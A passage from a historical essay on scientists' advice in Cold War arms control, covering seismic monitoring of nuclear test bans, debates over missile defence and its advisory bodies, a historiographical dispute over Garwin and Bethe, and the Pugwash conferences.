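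Carl Romney, the Air Force's leading seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number in those two countries at about zero. Richards and Zavales trace Romney's overestimate to three errors, each of which raised his total. He assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when the real number is around 7,500. He thought Penney's network would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, which was a full unit too pessimistic. He also underestimated how strong a signal a given explosion would produce.

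The Soviet delegation refused for months to discuss the new data but gave way in November 1959, and the scientists met again as Technical Working Group 2. Barth used the verbatim records to follow their arguments in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Fedorov had to protect the 1958 report because his government wanted a treaty based on it. He treated the report almost as a legal text, while Fisk insisted on taking new measurements into account.

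The first long dispute was about instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they thought was the best available. The Soviet scientists replied that it did not meet the 1958 specification, so its data were irrelevant. In the second week somebody noticed that the Russian and English versions of the specification differed. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake struck within eight hours, and the new instrument showed the first motion much less clearly than the other. The Soviet delegation still would not accept the Hardtack data.

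### The big hole

Teller had criticised both the Bethe panel and the Conference of Experts for ignoring deliberate evasion. At his suggestion, Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, looked for a way to hide an underground test and found one in theory. A bomb that goes off in contact with rock crushes and permanently deforms it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion of 300 kilotons, twenty times the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like one of a single kiloton.

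Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the working group. Because Bethe wanted a test ban and Latter did not, presenting it together made it harder to dismiss as propaganda. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on an enormous scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make no real difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller opposing a test ban, had come to help end testing or to prevent it from ending.

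Accounts differ on how this dispute ended. Barth finds no agreement in the records. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the American participants, write that the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the calculation and objected only that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. That objection was strong. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had already concluded in March 1959 that a cavity would probably reduce a bomb's apparent yield about tenfold, far less than Latter's figure. In September 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tonnes, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to dig. A government trying to do this secretly would also have had to hide the excavation.

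### Two formulas for the same explosions

Technical Working Group 2 argued longest over how to convert a bomb's yield into a seismic magnitude. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to exclude all readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from this "shadow zone" and the weak signals there lower the average. He also rejected two Californian stations with unusually low readings. The Americans wanted to use every reading, and the statistician John Tukey said other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way". The Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 for the Blanca explosion, while the Soviet scientists calculated 5.1.

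Each side then drew a line through its own figures for several explosions. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the American line was

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet line was

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common for each one-unit drop in magnitude. If the lines differ by d magnitude units at a given yield, the American line implies about 10^d times as many earthquakes that could be mistaken for the explosion.

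| Yield (kilotons) | American M | Soviet M | Gap | Ratio of confusable earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 | 1 |

The lines meet near 45 kilotons, so the two delegations disagreed most about the smallest tests. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviet scientists at 7,400, a ratio of 3.4, almost exactly what the formulas predict. In its final report the Soviet side lowered its figure to 3,000, about an eighth of the American number. The formulas alone cannot explain that difference, which would require a magnitude gap of 0.9. The two sides were also using different magnitude scales, and seismologists had not settled how to convert between them.

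Later measurements matched neither delegation's formula. In 1981 a seismologist gave the relation for the Nevada test site as 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which puts a one-kiloton explosion almost exactly halfway between the two formulas of 1959. At the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the relation was 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so a one-kiloton explosion there produces a stronger signal than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Neither delegation could have shown this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb underground. The difference between the sites comes from the hardness of the rock around the bomb and how well the deeper rock carries the waves.

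Barth observes that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed strongly among themselves about a test ban. The British fit this pattern less neatly, since their separate report supported the Americans on most points but not on magnitudes or the number of earthquakes. Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its experts to stress disagreement. There were so few data points that an honest scientist could defend either position.

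The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that the United States had probably made too much of the issue. Reliable counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and applying them to the Soviet Union introduced more uncertainty than all the new Hardtack data.

### How much detection was enough

No network could detect every test, so someone had to decide how large a secret test the United States could tolerate. The answer depended on what the Soviet Union could learn from small explosions, how likely it was to cheat, and what a treaty was worth. Some scientists had urged the Eisenhower administration to settle the figure before the 1958 conference, but it never did. Jacobson and Stein describe how the question fell to the delegation in Geneva. The Western scientists raised the figure from one kiloton to five,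 a national security decision that no minister had made.

In 1959 the U.S. government put the question to scientists again, at a second meeting. Secretary of State Christian Herter said it would be hard to accept a complete ban if the scientists concluded, "in their objective judgment", that the instruments could not deter cheating. But seismologists cannot measure whether a given chance of detection would deter a government. The meeting also let officials who disagreed about a ban postpone their own decision.

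The scientists ran into the same difficulty when they discussed which events inspectors should visit. Fisk complained that the Soviet rules would have classified the nuclear tests Blanca and Logan as earthquakes, while Fedorov complained that the American rules would have left most recorded events under suspicion. Both criticisms were accurate, or nearly so. A rule that dismisses fewer events as earthquakes misses fewer tests but sends inspectors to more earthquakes, and a government has to choose between those errors.

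In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March but asked for a moratorium on tests below it. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the offer. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that international inspectors inside the closed Soviet Union would be worth more than any gains from further testing. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, pointed out that a freeze would preserve an American lead in weapons. Eisenhower sided with Douglas and Dulles, although there had been no improvement in seismology.

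The threshold would also have worked differently than either government expected. Richards and Zavales calculate that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, so the limit the Soviet Union had offered to accept would have restricted its own tests much more than American ones. In 1960 the Soviet Union reported that 660 tonnes of ordinary explosive in Kirgizia had produced a signal like that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to believe this without further details, but it fits what seismologists later learned about the region.

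### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Kennedy administration dropped the 4.75 threshold in March 1962 and proposed a complete test ban with inspections. Its negotiator, Arthur Dean, told the Soviet side that there had been no great advance in detecting smaller events. The next day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk attributed the change to "increased scientific knowledge". The two sides also swapped positions on the evidence. The Soviet Union now said that progress in seismology made international monitoring unnecessary, while the West relied on the 1958 report.

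American research suggested that underground tests would be easier to monitor than previously thought, though there were setbacks. Better records reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961, was easier to detect than the five-kiloton Logan explosion. But seismologists estimated Gnome's depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, that estimate alone would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

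The remaining argument was about how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union each year. The United States had asked for about twenty, and by the end of 1962 was prepared to accept eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. Scientists from both countries had suggested sealed automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute. The governments discussed these too, and the Americans wanted at least seven while the Soviet side agreed to three. Better earthquake counts had helped reduce the American demand for inspections, but no calculation showed that eight inspections would deter cheating and three would not.

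Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a seismic signal 200-fold, and a complete ban already had too little support in the Senate. In July Khrushchev agreed to a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Frank Press, the one seismologist in the American delegation to Moscow, tried to meet Soviet colleagues but was told they were all away. The governments agreed on the text within ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not provide for inspections or international monitoring, because each side expected to detect violations with its own instruments.

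The limits of seismology were probably not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests, and the director of Los Alamos took a similar position. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had warned that tests too small to detect would still teach the Soviet Union most of what it wanted to know about new weapons. Better seismometers would not have changed the minds of people who held these views. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

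### What seismologists learned too late

The experts had planned their networks around using first motion to tell explosions from earthquakes, but it proved very unreliable because the start of a P-wave often disappears in the background noise. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that explosions produce weak surface waves, the slow waves that spread over the Earth's surface, and this finally provided a way to separate the two. A study published in 1963 compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Where the short-period waves were equally strong, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion.

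Seismologists distinguished explosions from earthquakes by measuring two magnitudes for each event, one from the waves that pass through the Earth's interior and one from the surface waves. An underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have reached about 6.1. Seismologists could recognise 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes simply because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea, and they identified the remaining 10% with the surface-wave test.

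Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. That conclusion depends on using magnitude 4.75 as the standard, a threshold Washington had proposed in 1960 and dropped in 1962, and they concede that the stations of the time would have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia. The conclusion is also about technical capability, so senators worried about decoupled tests of a few kilotons could have raised the same objection in 1969. Richards and Zavales also estimate that Penney's network, which was never built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the stated requirement.

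The progress owed much to the failed negotiations. The Berkner panel had recommended far more money for seismology, and the Defense Department increased government funding more than thirtyfold. The money paid for about 125 standardised stations around the world, whose earthquake records later supported the theory of plate tectonics.

### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on Sweden's initiative. Its members, seismologists appointed by their governments, studied how countries could collect and exchange seismic data, and left diplomats to decide what would count as adequate verification. The group met for two decades, including long periods when no test-ban negotiations were under way, and ran three international trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. In 1986 American scientists working outside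 official channels placed seismometers near the Soviet test site, which showed that the Soviet government could accept foreign instruments there. When governments negotiated a complete ban between 1994 and 1996, a working prototype of the monitoring system already existed.

The 1996 treaty's International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney had proposed. Fifty primary stations send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and the other 120 supply data on request. The system also has stations that detect sound waves in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales put the primary seismic network's detection threshold at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the later formulas hold for such small explosions, that corresponds to a yield of roughly 150 tonnes in Nevada and 25 tonnes at the former Soviet site.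 The system recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which probably yielded less than a kiloton. Under the treaty, member states receive the data and decide what an event was.

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so some violations will always fall below the detection threshold. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of tests with very low yields, but they have not published seismic evidence. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China used decoupling to hide its testing. Another American official then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded the 2020 event at magnitude 2.75. China denied the charge. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation,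 said the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, too weak for anyone to establish their cause from those data alone.

The seismic evidence leaves the size and cause of the event uncertain. By a rough calculation using the Semipalatinsk formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes of explosive in close contact with hard rock. If a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, as the Berkner panel expected, the yield would be about 50 tonnes. An American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 weakened the signal about 70-fold, which would imply almost 400 tonnes, within the range DiNanno mentioned. The same signal could also come from a small earthquake or an ordinary chemical explosion. Inspectors at the Chinese site could look for a cavity or radioactive traces, but the treaty permits inspections only after it enters into force.

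## Advisers on missile defence

The main question for advisers on missile defence was whether a weapon would work against an opponent trying to defeat it, whereas advisers on a test ban had to say how small an explosion their instruments could detect. American scientists have argued about missile defence since the 1950s. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost of US missile defence efforts so far at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, most of it for stopping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Four institutions gave much of the scientific advice, and they worked under very different rules.

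| Institution | Who chose the questions | What members could see | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) | The president, his science adviser and the committee's own panels | Secret intelligence and weapons data | Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
| JASON | Government agencies propose, and the group accepts or declines | Secrets, including the most restricted programmes | It survives on government contracts |
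| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Committees of Congress, with the consent of a board of 12 members | Secrets, where a study needed them | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| American Physical Society (APS) | The society | It varies; the 1987 panel saw secrets | It still produces studies |

OTA and the APS could publish their own studies, while PSAC and JASON needed the government's permission.

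### Decoys and costs

An ICBM's rocket burns for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. In the 1960s the US Army planned to use two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. The long-range Spartan would explode in space, and the short-range Sprint would intercept any remaining warheads in the atmosphere.

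In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. Short bits of wire, called chaff, reflect radar and can hide everything near them, and fragments of the spent rocket also act as decoys. Air resistance starts to separate light objects from heavy ones at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, but a defender who waits for this has less than a minute left and needs interceptors close to every city. The defender's own nuclear explosions can also temporarily blind its radars.

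An invented example shows what this does to the costs. Suppose an extra warhead costs the attacker $10 million, including its share of a missile, and nine balloon decoys cost another $1 million. The defender sees ten identical objects and fires two interceptors at each, at $5 million apiece. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is

R = (n × s × c) / a

where n is the number of objects that might be warheads, s the number of interceptors fired at each, c the price of an interceptor and a the attacker's cost for the whole group. Here R is 100/11, or about 9. If the defender's sensors could pick out the warhead, n would be 1 and R would fall to about 0.9. The attacker could then respond by adding more warheads to missiles it already had. At $3 million for each extra warhead, without any decoys, R is still above 3. Some warheads would also get through, because if each interceptor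 works four times out of five, two of them together still miss one warhead in 25.

In 1963 the physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, told Congress that offensive missiles would always have the advantage over defensive ones, as Physics World recounts. This was too strong a claim, because missile silos are easier to defend than cities. A silo can survive a near miss, so the defender can wait to intercept until the atmosphere has stripped away the decoys, and only some of the silos need to survive. In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said that any defence should be deployed only if it was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it would cost less than adding the offensive forces needed to overcome it.

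### From secret advice to the ABM Treaty

PSAC's military panel examined anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems for years. In October 1965 it recommended further design work and research, but warned that a decision to deploy might be to the "long-term net disadvantage" of the United States. In January 1967 President Johnson brought together the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors and asked them about a defence against a Soviet attack, which none of them favoured.

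Johnson was also under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That September his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave a speech explaining why a large system against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced a "thin" one, called Sentinel, against the missiles China was expected to build.

Two government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, then took the argument to the public. Garwin was a physicist at IBM who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had chaired the 1958 panel on monitoring a test ban. They could not reveal their secret advice, but they could explain countermeasures such as balloons and chaff using only textbook physics. In a March 1968 article in *Scientific American*, they argued that even China could afford such countermeasures. Von Hippel (2023) recalls in *A US-centric History of Physicists' Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy* that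 the article taught him and other physicists enough to explain the subject to the public.

The public had a more immediate reason to listen, because the Army wanted to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. A Seattle critic named Mack wrote to Bethe that the proposed base was five miles from the city centre. In the letter, quoted in *Stopping Sentinel*, Mack also argued that putting Sprint near cities made the thin system look like the beginning of a thick one, because the Army had originally designed Sprint to defend cities against a Soviet attack.

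In the theory of strategic stability, the relationship between two nuclear powers is stable if neither would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. A city defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike. This could make striking first more tempting, and the other side would probably build more missiles to be safe.

In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved it to the missile fields, where the technical case was stronger and fewer people lived nearby. The Senate hearings that followed let scientists give their views in public. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, describe officials publicly misrepresenting the confidential advice they had received on both systems. When senators asked David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, which independent scientists he had consulted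 about Safeguard, he named Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport, and he testified against Safeguard.

In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator that America's Minuteman missiles did not then need defending and that Safeguard would do little to protect them anyway. He added that he might support a different system, built to protect many low-value targets. His argument was narrower than the one against city defence, and it depended on estimates of Soviet missiles that outsiders could not check.

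The critics of Safeguard also made mistakes. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, calculated that about a quarter of the undefended Minuteman force would survive a Soviet attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, put the figure at 5%. At Wohlstetter's request, the Operations Research Society of America examined the dispute, and in 1971 it sharply criticised the opponents' calculations. Many scientists thought a professional society should not judge congressional testimony, but the society's criticisms of the arithmetic were largely sound.

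In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, so the amendment failed. Nixon then used the system as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country 200 interceptors across two sites, and a later protocol cut this to 100 at one site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

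Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the treaty. Adler attributes it to the spread of the experts' ideas, while von Hippel writes in *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, his obituary in Peace Magazine, that public opposition to interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. The two explanations are fairly compatible. Secret advice had not stopped Johnson, but once residents were angry, senators needed technical reasons to vote against a weapon, and the scientists already had them.

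The treaty was also relatively easy to verify. An ABM system needs huge radars that take years to build and are visible from satellites. In 1983 American intelligence found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The treaty did not restrict laboratory research, which satellites cannot detect.

### The end of PSAC

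Garwin had also led a review of the supersonic passenger aircraft that Nixon wanted to build. The White House kept the review secret, but Garwin used public information to testify against the aircraft before Congress, which stopped funding it in 1971. Nixon's staff thought Garwin was campaigning against the president while holding a White House pass.

In January 1973 Nixon abolished PSAC and the post of full-time science adviser, officially to reduce the White House staff. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, finds that the advisers' public opposition to the ABM system and the supersonic aircraft finally prompted him to act. Relations were already poor because many scientists opposed the Vietnam War. She adds that the weaker bodies that followed drew more of their members from military and industrial work, and that officials often expected them to approve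 decisions already made. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but later presidential science councils have had much less influence over weapons than PSAC had.

PSAC had been valuable to presidents because its members could see everything and reported to no department. That arrangement relied on the president's trust, and no law protected it. An adviser who lost an argument in private could either keep quiet or speak publicly, which would put the whole committee at risk.

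### Outside studies of Reagan's programme

In March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Supporters of the programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), had high hopes that lasers and particle beams could destroy missiles while their rockets were still burning, before they released any decoys. With PSAC gone, the most thorough independent reviews came from the APS and OTA.

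The APS panel had 17 members. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Several other members worked at weapons laboratories or military institutions, so supporters of SDI could hardly dismiss the panel as outsiders. The Pentagon gave the panel secret briefings, and in return the panel submitted its report for a security review, which delayed publication by about seven months, until April 1987.

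The advisers compared what existing devices could do with what a weapon would need, and avoided judging whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a good idea. They concluded that every candidate device needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality.

| Device | Shortfall found in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | At least 100 times in power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet, based on the ground) | At least 10,000 times in energy |
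| Neutral particle beam | About 100 times in both voltage and duty cycle (the share of time the beam is on) |
| X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion | Much of the basic physics still unproven |

The panel estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work. Officials at the SDI office called this too pessimistic, but the panel turned out to be closer to the truth. In 2010 an American aircraft destroyed a short-range missile with a chemical laser. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, had already said the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to be useful in practice. The Pentagon later cancelled the programme.

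The 1987 study had less effect on policy than its quality deserved, partly because it covered only beam weapons, while the administration's first deployment plan relied on small interceptors that would hit missiles directly. The APS's governing council also issued a statement against early deployment. Critics could use this advocacy to cast doubt on the panel, which had carefully avoided making any such recommendation.

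OTA advised Congress, which had to vote on the budget. In a 1984 paper for the office, Ashton Carter judged a near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither policy nor public hopes should depend on it. When the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, the office had outside experts review it and then refused. In a longer study in 1988, OTA examined whether the system would survive an attack and whether anyone could write reliable software for it. Because nobody could test the software under the conditions of a nuclear war, OTA saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used. After a long security review, the office published the study without its last chapters, which covered countermeasures and attacks on the defence itself. Those chapters were the part of the study closest to the old argument about decoys.

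The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to cut the legislature's own spending. OTA's equal representation of the parties had protected it from charges of bias, but it cost about $22 million a year and had little support among voters, and it closed in September 1995. Some conservatives still resented its work on SDI, but the wish for a visible saving probably mattered more. The law that created the office remains in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

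### JASON since 1960

A group of young physicists founded JASON in 1960 to work on defence problems during their summers. Most of its members hold university posts, so losing a government contract does not end their careers. JASON's early subjects included missile defence and test bans. During the Vietnam War the group helped design an electronic barrier against infiltration from North Vietnam, and antiwar protesters targeted its members.

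JASON both improves weapons technology and criticises it. In 1982 one of its members, William Happer, proposed a way to correct a laser beam for blurring by the atmosphere. A second laser would make sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometres up, and the sharpness of this artificial star would show how to adjust the beam. The government kept the idea secret until 1991. Astronomers now use it on large telescopes.

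JASON has twice come close to losing its contract. In 2002 it refused to let the Pentagon's research agency choose its new members, and after the dispute it moved to another part of the Defense Department. In April 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its support, which Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, called a "startling blow" to independent advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons and also used JASON's studies, offered the group an eight-month contract on similar terms. The agency later extended its support for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore its own, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*.

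JASON still depends on such contracts. In May 2026 Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon office, published *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services*, a notice inviting organisations to express interest in running the group's operations. The work involves four meetings a year, a secure facility and the highest levels of security clearance. Only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres may apply, because the Pentagon wants the research to be unbiased. The notice does not award a contract, but it shows that the Pentagon intended to keep using JASON.

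### The 2025 study and Golden Dome

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2016 Congress dropped the word "limited" from its description of the attack that the country's defences should stop. President Trump went much further in January 2025, when he ordered a programme, now called Golden Dome, to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries", in practice Russia and China. His executive order calls for interceptors in space and for beam weapons. *Golden Dome* (2025), a paper on the website of a group that supports missile defence, says that much of the technology is still immature or faces serious problems with cost, software and integration.

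The APS published its latest study a few days after the order, although the panel had begun work years earlier. Its ten members included scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore and a co-chair from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of missile defence. The society's policy panel commissioned the study, outside experts reviewed the draft, and the society's council approved its release.

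The panel studied a much easier problem than Golden Dome's. It asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession, within the next 15 years, and it left out multiple and manoeuvring warheads. It still judged that current defences have a low capability and will probably stay that way, mainly because of decoys in the coasting phase. Interceptors in orbit could attack earlier, but only a few are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. Stopping ten missiles launched together therefore takes roughly ten times as many interceptors in orbit as stopping one.

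The APS does not always conclude that a defence is useless. An earlier panel studied shooting down missiles in their boost phase, and three of its members defended the results in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004). They agreed with a critic that interceptors carried by aircraft could help in limited circumstances. The critic was more optimistic than they were, partly because he assumed the use of an airborne radar that did not yet exist.

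The society has also had to correct its recent study, which it first issued in January 2022 and revised in February 2025. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance has republished a news article under the headline *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense*. Open publication let opponents find errors, which is harder when a committee reports in secret. The study explicitly excludes the questions of whether an imperfect defence might deter an attack or help in negotiations.

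### Wilson's case against the advisers

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025), a historian of science at Harvard, disputes the account given so far, in which scientists mostly restrained weapons programmes. He calls the leading advisers "R&D elites" and argues that they represented the laboratories, universities and contractors that depended on military research. In his account, they consistently favoured more research on better weapons, even when they opposed deploying them. They also treated disarmament as utopian, he argues, which narrowed the public debate to which weapons were stabilising.

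In a Harvard Gazette interview, Wilson says that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory missiles before they had a theory of stability. He says they later used the theory flexibly to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

Wilson found that Garwin and Bethe's first draft of their 1968 article supported a light ABM system and that the editors of *Scientific American* pushed them towards the opposition they became famous for. Matias (2026) retells this story in *Strange Stability* and adds that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias studies technology policy and writes that he is not a historian. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) also praised the book, calling it a "sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology".

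Wilson summarised his case against the two physicists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026. Von Hippel and Herbert Lin, who works on security policy, wrote replies. Garwin's son Tom also replied, calling the article a "false and incoherent vilification".

The historian Barton Bernstein went through the documents and points out in *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026) that Wilson described PSAC as finding "valid arguments" in its 1960 recommendation on an early ABM system, when the committee had written that there "may be valid arguments". Wilson also quoted the 1965 panel's support for design work but left out its warning of a net disadvantage. Bernstein suggests that the panel may have offered research money as a compromise to avoid deployment.

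Bernstein also questions whether Garwin concealed anything. In the 1969 letter to senators, Garwin wrote that he had contributed to the concepts used in Safeguard, although disclosing technical work is different from disclosing who paid for it. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, which is a serious problem for the claim about Garwin's money. Bethe did consult for such contractors, but Bernstein sees no proof that this shaped his views.

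Wilson writes that it is "hard to say" why the two men accepted the editors' changes, then suggests they calculated that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein is right that this suggestion is a guess. The printed article may also have been less hostile to ABM systems than its reputation suggests. According to its subheading, countermeasures could "nullify" any system yet visualised, but the two men wrote of reducing a system's effectiveness. A physicist who later wrote a book about Bethe read the article as allowing that a defence might work for a single point, such as a missile site.

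The broader claim that the advisers narrowed the debate is stronger than the claim about their motives. PSAC's panel did recommend more research, and the ABM Treaty did protect it. But there was also a practical reason to limit deployment and not research, because satellites could count radars but could not inspect laboratories. The advisers' interests and the limits of verification both favoured the treaty's terms, so the terms cannot show which mattered more. Private letters might, but the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies of the documents online.

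## Soviet and American scientists working outside official channels

Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and other American advisers on nuclear weapons also discussed arms control privately with Soviet physicists. Participants in such talks, known as track-two dialogues, do not speak for their governments, so their statements are not binding. But some know ministers or heads of state and can tell them which ideas the other side might accept.

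Governments can find unofficial research useful because they rarely pay for research on a policy they have not yet chosen. If an official study found that a test ban was easy to monitor, for example, the government could no longer give poor monitoring as its reason for refusing one. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), von Hippel compared independent scientists to scouts who map the technical ground before the government's own experts move in.

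### Pugwash

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell read out a statement, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how a small committee ran the later conferences. It chose the guests, forbade them to attribute remarks outside the room, and set aside private rooms for unplanned conversations.

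The Pugwash organisers liked to say that scientists could put national loyalties aside, which Kraft and Sachse call a myth, though one that helped bring people together for talks. The Soviet state picked its participants for their political reliability and questioned them when they came home. Western participants could criticise their governments, which often distrusted them in return. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some official arms control advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But Washington and London were also starting to find the conferences useful, because a Soviet participant close to the Kremlin could take an idea there.

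Missile defence is the best-known example. In 1964 American scientists argued against it to Soviet colleagues. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government, and von Hippel thinks they contributed to the ABM Treaty.

In 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the treaties on nuclear tests, proliferation and missile defence. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), the political scientist Evangelista cites the report as a Soviet assessment of what Pugwash had achieved. But he also notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash group and was trying to justify further state support for it, so the report is weak evidence that Pugwash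 caused the six agreements.

### The academies and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

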